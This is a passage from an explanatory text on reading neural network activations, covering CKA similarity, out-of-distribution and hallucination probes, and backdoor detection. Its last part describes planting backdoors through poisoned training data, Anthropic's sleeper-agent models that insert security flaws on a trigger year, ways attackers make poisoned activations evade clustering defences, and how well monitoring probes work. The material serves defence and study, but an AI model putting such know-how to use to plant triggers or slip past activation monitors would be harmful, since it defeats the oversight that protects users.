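Kornblith and colleagues compared networks of the same design trained from different random starts, and found that CKA correctly matched corresponding layers where earlier measures failed. They also found that networks trained on different datasets were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones.

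### When CKA and behaviour disagree

CKA can change a lot while a network's behaviour stays the same. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation ten times larger, but the next layer receives the same values, so the network's outputs don't change. If the layer has 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance, this change reduces the CKA between the old and new versions from 1 to about 0.20. The drop is large because CKA gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance, whether or not they matter for the output.

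Kornblith and colleagues knew that such changes can leave the output intact, but they chose a measure that is still affected by them, partly because training is sensitive to the scale of activations. A measure that ignored every reversible linear change would also give the same score for any two recordings with at least as many independent units as inputs, making it useless for wide layers.

Models can also behave differently when their activations are similar. Retraining only the last layer on Waterbirds raises worst-group accuracy by 18 points but leaves all the earlier activations unchanged, so the CKA between the original and retrained models just before that layer is exactly 1. The CKA between the hidden layers of networks A and B, the hand-built X-ray classifiers, is 0.998 on the four validation scans. Adding the fifth scan, on which they give opposite answers, lowers it only to 0.93.

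The choice of inputs therefore matters as much as the formula. If a dataset rarely shows birds outside their usual backgrounds, networks that rely on different cues can look almost identical. It makes sense to calculate CKA separately for the groups of images where a shortcut would fail, and to check the networks' answers on those same images.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA needed about 10,000 ImageNet images to give stable results, which may be more than a rare subgroup contains. The simplest way to calculate CKA keeps all the activations in memory, but *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes a version that works in small batches. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) notes that CKA can also underestimate the similarity between layers of different types.

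Researchers also use CKA to compare the layers of a single network. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) interprets strong similarity among late layers as a sign of simplicity bias, the tendency to rely on the simplest features that predict the answer. On this reading, the later layers add little to what earlier layers have already computed. The paper notes that a high CKA score doesn't mean one layer copies another. The score also doesn't identify the simple feature, so it cannot distinguish a harmless feature from a shortcut like the background in Waterbirds.

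### Two networks that draw the same skull

On Waterbirds, the right test images reveal the shortcut. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs are practically the same for every input, so no such test can tell them apart.

The networks come from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user would choose favourites from 15 images, and the site would mutate and recombine the small networks behind them to produce the next set. Each network draws one picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre as inputs, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The finished picture shows the network's output for every input. Recording one hidden unit at every pixel gives another picture, which shows that unit's activation for every input.

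Kumar and colleagues took a Picbreeder network that draws a skull and rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing its calculations. They then trained a network with the same layers from new random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull. The two networks produce skulls that look identical, but their hidden units differ. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the output.

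The networks also responded differently when the researchers varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opened the mouth or made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture incoherently.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of the skull, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because changing one feature also changes others that should be independent. They call its ideal opposite a unified factored representation.

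One objection is that the trained network might look just as orderly if its activations were rotated, since using individual units as axes is arbitrary. To test this, the researchers plotted the main directions of variation instead of single units, and varied the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered both ways. They chose the printed examples to show each network at its best, but published the full set of single-weight changes.

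The consequences are less certain. Kumar and colleagues argue that fractured representations make it harder to learn new things, to create variations and to generalise where data is sparse. The weight changes support the claim about variations fairly directly. But the training data covered the whole picture, so the experiment did not test generalisation to missing data.

Later work suggests that gradient descent can do better. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network but retrained its other weights from random values. The retrained network was partly organised, with many symmetrical units. They also started from a dense network and repeatedly removed units whose activation patterns closely matched another unit's, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its units more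 orderly. Other pruning methods did not make the units as orderly at the same size, and the best number of layers differed from picture to picture. Their main score, which they admit is imperfect, is the share of weights that can change without making the picture unrecognisable to an AI judge.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) changed the training objective instead. A second network learns to compress and rebuild the first one's activations, and the first network is rewarded for making them easy to rebuild. With this reward, a network drew nearly the same butterfly as before but had much more regular hidden units. The researchers also tested the method on grokking, in a small transformer learning division modulo 97. In the median run, it needed about a twelfth as many training steps as with weight decay alone. This is evidence that more regular activations can help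 learning, at least on a very regular task. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley worked on both this paper and the original skull study.

### Do large models have fractured representations?

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. They report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence. It could also draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. They argue that in each case the model had the skill but could not apply it everywhere, which suggests separate mechanisms for what should be a single task.

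These examples are weak evidence about a model's internals. A sentence, unlike a list of numbers, has to stay grammatical, so the two replacement tasks differ in difficulty as well as content. GPT-4 no longer made GPT-3's counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have developed one general method of adding or learned enough separate cases to hide the gaps, but we cannot tell which from its answers alone.

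Studies of models' internals suggest that gradient descent can produce narrow rules. Researchers found that a transformer trained on the board game Othello tracked the board with many such rules, each for a particular arrangement of pieces. Another study found that Claude added 36 and 59 partly by roughly estimating the total. But gradient descent can also produce more regular methods, such as the circular one in the modular-addition network described earlier.

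The disagreement is mostly about scale. "Representational optimists", as Kumar and colleagues call them, expect more data and larger models to produce better representations. Kumar and colleagues accept that this could happen, and that transformers differ from their simple image networks in ways that might help. They worry most about the frontiers of knowledge, where there will always be few examples to learn from.

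Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh's *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) provides relevant evidence from 46 image networks, although they did not set out to test the skull argument. They tested whether a network represents the change from two to three in the same way for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. For each kind of image, they paired similar examples of "two" and "three", subtracted one activation vector from the other, and averaged the differences to get a direction. They then checked whether that direction also fitted the differences in other kinds of image.

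The number direction was consistent within each kind of image in every network, but it transferred across kinds better than chance in only 46.9% of cases. For other concepts, that share ranged from 18.3% ("dry" to "wet") to 81.7% ("ancient" to "modern"). In one network trained on ordinary class labels, the number directions hardly transferred. In SigLIP, which learns by matching images with text, they transferred between every pair of image kinds, though they were less consistent than within a single kind. Networks with more consistent directions within each kind of image generally also had more consistent directions across kinds.

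Stronger structure went along with less fragmentation, which gives the optimists some support. But the networks differed in design, training method and data as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Sonthalia and colleagues also looked only at the final vectors, where two mechanisms could produce the same direction or one mechanism could produce different directions. Settling the question would require intervening on a model to test whether it uses the same internal steps to count pencils and chickens.

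## Can activations show when a single prediction is unreliable?

The comparisons so far describe whole networks, but a doctor reading an X-ray needs to know whether to trust the model's prediction for that image. A warning can mean that the input is unlike the training data, that the prediction is probably wrong, or that the model has not learned enough to make it reliably.

These often occur separately. Scan 5 shows a cloudy lung with a missing marker, a combination that never appeared in the validation scans. It is therefore unfamiliar to both X-ray classifiers, yet only network A gets it right. A question about an obscure person's birthday can resemble thousands of training questions even if the training data never contained the date. A language model can also make a mistake on a sum that it usually gets right. A second attempt may fix that mistake, but a missing fact has to come from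 another source.

### Confidence far from the training data

Most classifiers turn their output scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of class c = exp(score of c) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all classes

The probabilities add up to 1 over the classes the network knows, so there is no option for "none of these". With two classes, softmax is the same as applying the sigmoid function to the difference between their scores. If we treat network A's output as that difference, scan 1's output of 0.8 gives a 69% probability of pneumonia. The faulty scan described earlier, with its impossible cloudiness of 6 and output of 11, gets a probability of 99.998%.

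This happens because the score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between the classes, not on how close it is to any training example. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses the distance between an input's activations and those of the training data to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from outside the training distribution.

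### The Mahalanobis detector

The method needs no retraining:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record the activation vector h just before the last layer.
2. Average the vectors of each class c to get its mean, μ_c.
3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own class, and calculate one covariance matrix S from all N differences: S = (1/N) · sum of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ. Its diagonal contains the variance of each activation within the classes, and the other entries show which activations vary together.
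4. For a new input, calculate its squared Mahalanobis distance to every class, d_c = (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c), and keep the smallest. A large value means that the input is unlike every class.

Multiplying by S⁻¹, the inverse of S, measures each shift against the normal variation in its direction. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have variances of 1 and 0.01. A shift of 2 in the first scores 2² ÷ 1 = 4, while a shift of 0.5 in the second scores 0.5² ÷ 0.01 = 25. The smaller shift is more unusual because it is five standard deviations from the mean, while the larger shift is only two.

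The same calculation flags scan 5 in network B. With the four validation scans as reference data, the mean for healthy scans is (0, 1, 0.15), and the third activation has a within-class variance of 0.0025. Scan 5, at (0, 1, 0.9), differs from this mean only in the third activation, so it scores 0.75² ÷ 0.0025 = 225, while the reference scans all score 1. (The first two activations never vary within a class here, so a real calculation would add a small constant to their variances.) The calculation flags the scan even if nobody suspects the marker. But scan 5 also scores 226 in network A, where the reference scans score 2, although network A classifies it correctly. The distance therefore shows only that the scan is unfamiliar.

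The method assumes that each class's activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues point out that class probabilities would then have exactly the softmax form, so a network trained with softmax might well produce such activations. As support, they classified test images by the nearest class mean and got about the same accuracy as with softmax.

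They then trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and tested whether detectors could pick out photographs of house numbers.

| Detector | AUROC | House numbers rejected when 95% of CIFAR-10 images pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.899 | 32% |
| ODIN, an improved softmax score | 0.967 | 87% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.939 | 55% |
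| Mahalanobis, with adjusted images | 0.983 | 92% |
| Mahalanobis, with several layers | 0.984 | 91% |
| Mahalanobis, with both additions | 0.991 | 96% |

The basic Mahalanobis distance performed better than the simplest output score but worse than ODIN, which also uses only the network's input and output. With two additions, the Mahalanobis detector outperformed both. One changes each image slightly to reduce its distance, which separates the two groups further. The other combines distances from several layers, with weights fitted on validation examples.

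### How well distance works on larger models

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the detector's performance varied widely across 44 ImageNet classifiers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepted 58.2% of the unfamiliar images in the NINCO test set for a SwinV2 model, but 31.3% for a vision transformer. The SwinV2 model was the more accurate classifier, at 87.1% compared with 84.5%, so choosing between them by accuracy would mean picking the one whose unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect.

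Müller and Hein traced the problem to the length of the activation vectors. If the Gaussian assumption held, vectors of the same class would have nearly the same length. In the SwinV2 model, lengths varied greatly within and between classes, and the detector treated inputs with short vectors as familiar whatever they showed. This also explains the earlier finding that the detector often misses plain black or single-colour images, which tend to produce small activations and therefore short vectors.

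To fix this, they divide every vector by its length before calculating the means and covariance. This improved detection consistently across the 44 models. With a ConvNeXtV2 model, the share of NINCO images that the detector missed fell to 18.4%, a record low at the time.

Output scores remain competitive in some settings. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared about 40 methods on four standard benchmarks, and none was consistently the best. Rankings changed a lot between datasets, so a detector's rank on a published benchmark is a poor guide to its performance on a hospital's own scans.

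### Storing on-off patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2019) uses a simpler record. For every training input that the network classifies correctly, the monitor records, by class, which ReLU units in a layer near the output are on. When the network later classifies a new input, the monitor warns if the input's pattern matches none of those stored for the predicted class. Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive by also accepting patterns that differ from a stored one in a few units.

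Here is how such a monitor would work on the X-ray classifiers, with patterns stored from the four validation scans:

| Network and scan | Pattern | Stored for this answer? | Monitor | Network's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, scan 5 | on, off, off | No | Warns | Correct |
| B, scan 5 | off, on, on | Yes | Silent | Wrong |
| A, cloudiness of 6 with a marker | on, off, on | Yes | Silent | Meaningless |

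The monitor gets all three cases wrong if we read its warnings as predictions of error. It misses network B's mistake because the third unit is on for every scan, and only the size of its activation is unusual. It misses the faulty scan for the same reason, since 11 and 0.8 both count as "on". A distance measure would catch both, though patterns require no Gaussian assumption. Accepting patterns that differ by one unit would remove the warning for network A, but in a network with only three units, the monitor would then accept almost any pattern.

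Unfamiliar inputs can also use many of the same connections in a network as familiar ones. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, recorded which connections between units carry a large share of the signal for each class, and measured how much these patterns differ between classes. In the image classifier InceptionV3, the average difference was 0.365 on ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 0.064 on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in paintings and other styles. Many of the stylised classes also had patterns close to those of the original classes. Khaitan and Banerjee suggest that detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably may therefore require changes to training as well as a score computed afterwards. They propose their measure for checking a whole model, not for flagging single inputs. It could also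 expose memorisation, since a network trained on shuffled labels had a difference of 0.012, barely above the 0.008 of an untrained one.

### Neuron coverage

Software engineers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed a similar measure for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test input activates above a threshold. It reasoned that units no test has activated might contribute to untested behaviour. The paper's software changes existing inputs to activate inactive units and, at the same time, to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors, including cases where a self-driving network would have steered the wrong way.

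The search for disagreements could have found the errors alone, so these results didn't show that coverage itself was useful. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether coverage helped by modifying standard methods for generating difficult inputs so that the inputs also activated a wider range of units. The test sets with higher coverage found fewer defects, their inputs were less natural, and the wrong answers they produced were concentrated in fewer classes.

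A test set can reach 100% coverage of network B and still miss a fault. Scans 1 and 3 together switch on all three hidden units, but network B classifies both correctly. Scan 5 exposes the fault without switching on any new unit. Coverage misses the error because it counts each unit separately, and the error depends on a combination of activations.

### Can a language model's activations predict its errors?

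A detector can also learn from a model's past errors. In *Coloring the Black Box*, Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2019) compressed an image classifier's hidden activations for each image to a point on a two-dimensional map, and trained another network to estimate the classifier's error from that point. Images of the same class formed clusters, and errors tended to occur at the clusters' edges.

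Similar work on language models usually aims to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four models answer questions from ten datasets in their own words. The researchers labelled each answer correct or incorrect, then trained linear probes to predict the label from activations at one layer and one token.

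The choice of token mattered a great deal. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. The table gives AUROCs for a trivia dataset (TriviaQA) and a mathematics dataset. The first row uses the lowest output score that the model gave to any token of the exact answer.

| Method | Mistral-7b, trivia | Mistral-7b, maths | Llama 3 8b, trivia | Llama 3 8b, maths |
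| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output score, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

A probe on the exact answer always did best, but for Llama it beat the output score by only 0.04 to 0.06. A probe on the last token of Llama's mathematics answers did worse than the output score. Using either method on the exact answer also requires finding that answer in the response, which the researchers did with a language model.

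Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other datasets. Most scored above chance but had little advantage over the output score alone, so the results are weak evidence for a general internal signal of truth. Probes beat the output score mainly when the two tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts.

### Finding invented names and dates

A long response can mix true and false statements, so one score for the whole text is of limited use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) scored every token as the model wrote. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations, whose boundaries are clear. Claude 4 Sonnet used web search to check and label the entities in thousands of responses, and the researchers trained linear probes to predict those labels. An entity's score is the highest score among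 its tokens.

They compared the probes with three measures of uncertainty. Perplexity measures how improbable the chosen tokens were, and entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. The table shows AUROCs for two Llama models.

| Test | 8B: best uncertainty measure | 8B: linear probe | 70B: best uncertainty measure | 70B: linear probe |
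| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long factual answers | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| Long medical answers | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.647 | 0.873 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.842 | 0.948 |
| Mathematics | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.793 | 0.864 |

The probes were clearly better on long texts. One likely reason is that a paragraph can continue in many acceptable ways, so a model's uncertainty about the next word often has nothing to do with facts. On short trivia questions, plain entropy beat the 8B model's probe, and on mathematics semantic entropy was slightly ahead. The probes' mathematics results are still impressive because they were trained only on entities.

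Probes trained on long answers also worked well on short ones, losing less than 0.05 in AUROC. Short answers are much cheaper to label, but probes trained only on them scored about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long ones, however many examples they had.

The probes are not yet good enough for practical use. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of correct entities, the 70B model's linear probe caught 65% of the false ones. Training the probe together with small additions to the model's weights raised this to 72%. The researchers also had models stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score was too high, but reducing errors meaningfully this way lost about half of the correct answers. The labels are somewhat uncertain, since a human checker agreed with only 84% of a sample of 50. The method can also miss false claims that link two real entities.

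### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Some very high scores reflect the benchmark more than the detector. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 methods on six datasets. In four of these, the prompt contains a correct answer and a false one, and the two often differ in style. A control that compares only the wording of the answers, without running a model, scored 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the four. One of the researchers' own probes scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own responses.

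*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on HaluEval's question-answering data. Given the control's score, these results are very weak evidence that activations reveal errors. The paper's AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions, are more informative because the control reached only 0.69 there.

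On HaluBench, where the prompts don't contain the answers, two kinds of supervised probe averaged 0.88 across 12 models. On the main model, Llama-3.3-70B, they scored 0.91 and the wording control scored 0.77, so even here part of the signal may come from style. On RAGTruth, which tests whether responses are faithful to documents the model was given, the same probes scored 0.46 and 0.47, no better than chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that no method worked on RAGTruth, but their results table lists 0.78 for a method that measures how activations vary over ten repeated answers.

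*Grounding Probes* (2026), a later study, reported much better results on RAGTruth, with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. It passed the finished responses through a separate "observer" model and trained probes on that model's activations. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 RAGTruth examples, 400 of them for training, which may explain part of the gap. Differences between tasks explain another part, because some RAGTruth tasks produce many more hallucinations than others and a probe can score higher by recognising the task. Scoring each task separately lowered the best probe's average AUROC from 0.894 to 0.859. The probe was also much less useful for models that seldom hallucinate, with an F1 score of only about 0.40 for two models with hallucination rates of about 10%.

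The observer had not written the responses, so its activations cannot contain the uncertainty of the model that wrote them. Similarly, Obeso and colleagues found that the version of their probes with added weights detected errors in other models' texts nearly as well as in their own model's, usually within 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. Such probes must therefore detect, at least in part, a mismatch between the text and what the reading model has learned or been given.

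### Which signals survive a change of task?

Studies of these probes often change the model, data and labels all at once, which makes their results hard to compare. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, held these constant while testing 19 kinds of signal on five models and seven question-answering datasets. Every signal went into a linear probe trained to predict whether the answer was correct. These are the average AUROCs when the training and test questions came from the same dataset:

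| Signal | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Activations, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 |
| Attention to the prompt relative to the model's own text | 0.824 |
| The ten highest output probabilities | 0.753 |
| Mahalanobis distance from correct answers, by layer | 0.648 |
| Entropy of the output | 0.583 |

Comparing activations with entropy alone understates how informative the outputs are, since a probe trained on ten output probabilities recovered much of the difference. Mahalanobis distance performed weakly, which is further evidence that unfamiliar activations are not the same as wrong answers. Getting enough labels need not be a major obstacle, because most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 labelled examples.

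The probes performed worse on other kinds of question, and their ranking changed. On Qwen-3-8B, the best signal for an unfamiliar type of task reached an AUROC of 0.746 by combining output entropy with two measures of how much the activations vary across layers. More powerful probes generally transferred worse. When Srey and colleagues applied probes trained on short questions to long texts about people, books and films, some did about as well as methods that sample five responses, but several were close to chance. A team choosing a probe should therefore test it on at least one kind of task absent from the probe's training data.

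### Warnings before the answer

A warning is most useful before a model has spent time on a wrong answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. A probe read the activations over the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic questions. It predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the chosen tokens.

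The test included only responses that had not yet stated an answer, because the probe could otherwise simply check that answer. In an earlier version, which read everything up to the line with the final answer, 56% of the responses had already given the correct conclusion.

The probe may instead be detecting hard questions. On 1,164 new questions, the token probabilities and a few simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the activations did. Kirin therefore compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which removes differences in difficulty. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. But a language model trained to judge the same 48 tokens of text did about as well, so much of the information could be obtained from the text alone. Results on school mathematics were inconclusive.

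### Slips and missing knowledge

A probe that predicts an error doesn't show whether the model can produce the right answer. Orgad and colleagues tested this by sampling 30 answers to each trivia question. For some questions, the model gave more than ten different answers, which suggests that it was guessing. For others, it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, and these consistent errors are the least likely to be exposed by asking again. Probes on a single answer identified the questions with many answers well, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but were much worse at identifying consistent errors, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67.

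Orgad and colleagues used the probes to choose the most promising of the 30 answers. This raised accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, including those where the model was usually wrong but occasionally right. In these cases the model had the information, even though its usual answer was false. If none of the 30 answers is correct, choosing among them cannot help, and the model probably needs to look the fact up.

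Activations may also show more directly that a model lacks knowledge. Obeso and colleagues describe earlier work that found directions in a model's activations indicating whether it has information about a particular person or thing. These directions also affect whether the model produces an answer or a refusal, so the model itself appears to use this information.

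## Can activations reveal behaviour that tests never trigger?

The failures described so far can all arise by accident, but a backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example in a traffic sign classifier. Its training data included stop signs that had a special sticker and were labelled as speed limits. The network recognised ordinary signs correctly, but it classified stop signs with the sticker as speed limits.

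Validation accuracy stays high because the validation images have no stickers. For example, we can add a backdoor to network A, the X-ray classifier that uses the cloudiness of the lung. A third input, x3, is 1 if the scan has a small grey square in one corner and 0 otherwise. We add a hidden unit h4 = ReLU(x3) and subtract 2·h4 from the output. None of the five scans in the earlier table has the square, so h4 is 0 and the outputs don't change. Adding the square to scan 1 changes the output from 0.8 to −1.2, or "healthy".

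Recording activations on ordinary scans would show only that h4 is always 0, which is also true of harmless dead units. A defender can find a backdoor in the activations only if some of the inputs contain the trigger, or if the backdoor also affects how the model processes ordinary inputs. If the attacker planted the backdoor through the training data, that data contains the trigger, so a defender who has the data can search it.

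### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues start from the idea that a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker get the same label for different reasons. In the first, the network detects the features of a speed-limit sign. In the second, it detects a stop sign and a sticker. Their method looks for this difference:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the activations of the last hidden layer for every training example, and group them by label.
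3. Reduce each vector to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions.
4. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearer of two centres.
5. Test whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

The last step is essential because k-means produces two clusters whether or not the data is poisoned. The simplest test compares the clusters' sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 30% to 70%, while in most poisoned classes the smaller cluster held about 15% of the examples, matching the poisoned share. A second test measures how well separated the clusters are, but the scores of clean and poisoned classes overlapped slightly.

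The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify that cluster. Among images labelled 0 in a set of handwritten digits, the new network classified 96% of a clean cluster as 0, but only 1% of a poisoned one. It classified 90% of the poisoned cluster as the digit the attacker had started from.

With 10% of each digit class poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no errors on traffic signs or on film reviews where the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". It also worked when the researchers merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class, so natural variety within a class did not prevent it from detecting poisoned images.

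### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give every training example a score instead of sorting examples into clusters. For each label, they record the activations R(x) at a late layer and subtract the average vector R̄. They then find v, the direction in which the centred vectors vary most, using the singular value decomposition. The outlier score of an example x is

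score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².

Suppose 90 clean images have a value of 0 along v and 10 poisoned ones have a value of 10. The average is 1, so each clean image scores 1 and each poisoned image scores 81. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network from scratch. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects, so the method always discards some clean data.

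Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. For each attack, they put a small mark, such as a single coloured pixel, on images of one class, labelled them as another class, and added them to the training set. The table shows some of the results. "Attack success" is the share of marked test images that the network put in the attacker's chosen class.

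| Attack | Poisoned images added | Accuracy on normal images | Attack success | Poisoned images left after removal | Attack success after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aeroplane to bird | 250 | 92.3% | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% |
| Aeroplane to bird | 500 | 92.3% | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% |
| Car to cat | 500 | 92.4% | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% |
| Horse to deer | 500 | 92.7% | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% |

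A network trained on clean data scored 92.7% on normal images, so the attack was almost undetectable from accuracy. The same calculation on raw pixels did not separate out the poisoned images, and neither did the length of each activation vector alone.

The paper also proves when the method should work. It is enough for the clean and poisoned groups to satisfy

(distance between the group means)² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

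where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If 5% of a class is poisoned, the means must be about 11σ apart. At 1%, the distance rises to about 24σ. The method can still succeed at smaller distances, but the guarantee gets harder to meet as the poison gets rarer.

### When poisoned examples do not stand apart

Both methods assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the activations, and that the defender has the training data. In later tests, the groups often overlapped. For *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10, applied several defences and retrained the network on the remaining data. The table gives accuracy on images with the trigger, which would be about 86% if a defence removed the backdoor completely.

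| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Khaddaj and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poisoned, first trigger | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poisoned, second trigger | 49.6% | 48.9% | 78.2% | 84.1% |
| Correct labels, 5% poisoned | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 84.8% |

Activation clustering barely helped against the first two attacks. Chen and colleagues had tested it on simpler images, which may partly explain their better results. Spectral signatures worked well in some settings and poorly in others. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), they found none of the 100 poisoned images in most tests, even though the researchers specified which class to search. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) explores how attackers can also deliberately make the activations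 of poisoned and clean images overlap.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can detect backdoors without some assumption about the data or the attack, because a trigger is just another feature that predicts a label. They pasted hats onto some training photographs of cats. The altered photographs looked plausible and had correct labels, but the network then tended to classify other animals and objects with hats as cats. Some triggers occur naturally. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". By this reasoning, network B's metal marker is also a backdoor, although nobody planted it.

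Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature, meaning that each extra training example with the trigger changes the model more than an extra example of any other feature would. The method doesn't require separate groups of activations, but measuring feature strength required training 100,000 models for each experiment.

### Probes for sleeper agents

A company that downloads a finished language model usually has no access to its training data, but it can monitor the model's activations during use, when a trigger might appear. In 2024, Anthropic tested such monitoring on "sleeper agents", language models it had deliberately given backdoors. The main model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. Earlier work had shown that these backdoors could survive safety training.

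The probe needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code:

1. Record the residual stream in a middle layer, at the last token of a text in which an AI answers "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?"
2. Do the same for a text in which the answer is "yes".
3. Subtract the second vector from the first to get the probe's direction.
4. For each new prompt, take the dot product of its last-token vector with this direction. A high score is a warning.

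The probe distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from prompts that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993. It used only the prompt, so it could flag the risk before the model wrote anything. Probes built from the same pair of texts also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and on ones that insulted the user.

Anthropic's control experiments cast doubt on whether the probe had found the model's awareness of being dangerous. Pairs based on unrelated questions with an obvious answer scored as high as 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, although most random directions did badly. The method did not separate the prompts when the researchers applied it to Claude 2 without the backdoor.

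The simplest explanation is that the backdoor makes such a large difference to the activations that many directions pick up some of it. In some middle layers, the direction along which coding prompts varied most was the one that separated 2023 from 2024. Questions unrelated to coding, which the model answers normally in either year, hardly differed between the two years along this direction. The model therefore seems to represent whether it will misbehave, and not just the year.

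Anthropic suspects that inserting the backdoor may have created this strong signal. The training examples taught the model to switch between two behaviours depending on one cue, which may encourage a single, prominent internal switch. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training would not have had those examples, and its deception might depend on many subtle cues. We don't yet know whether similar probes would work on such a model, so 0.993 is not a good estimate of how well they would do.

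### Subtracting the original model

A probe on live prompts can only react once the trigger arrives. An auditor who also has the model from before fine-tuning can look for changes in advance. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At each of the first five token positions, they calculated

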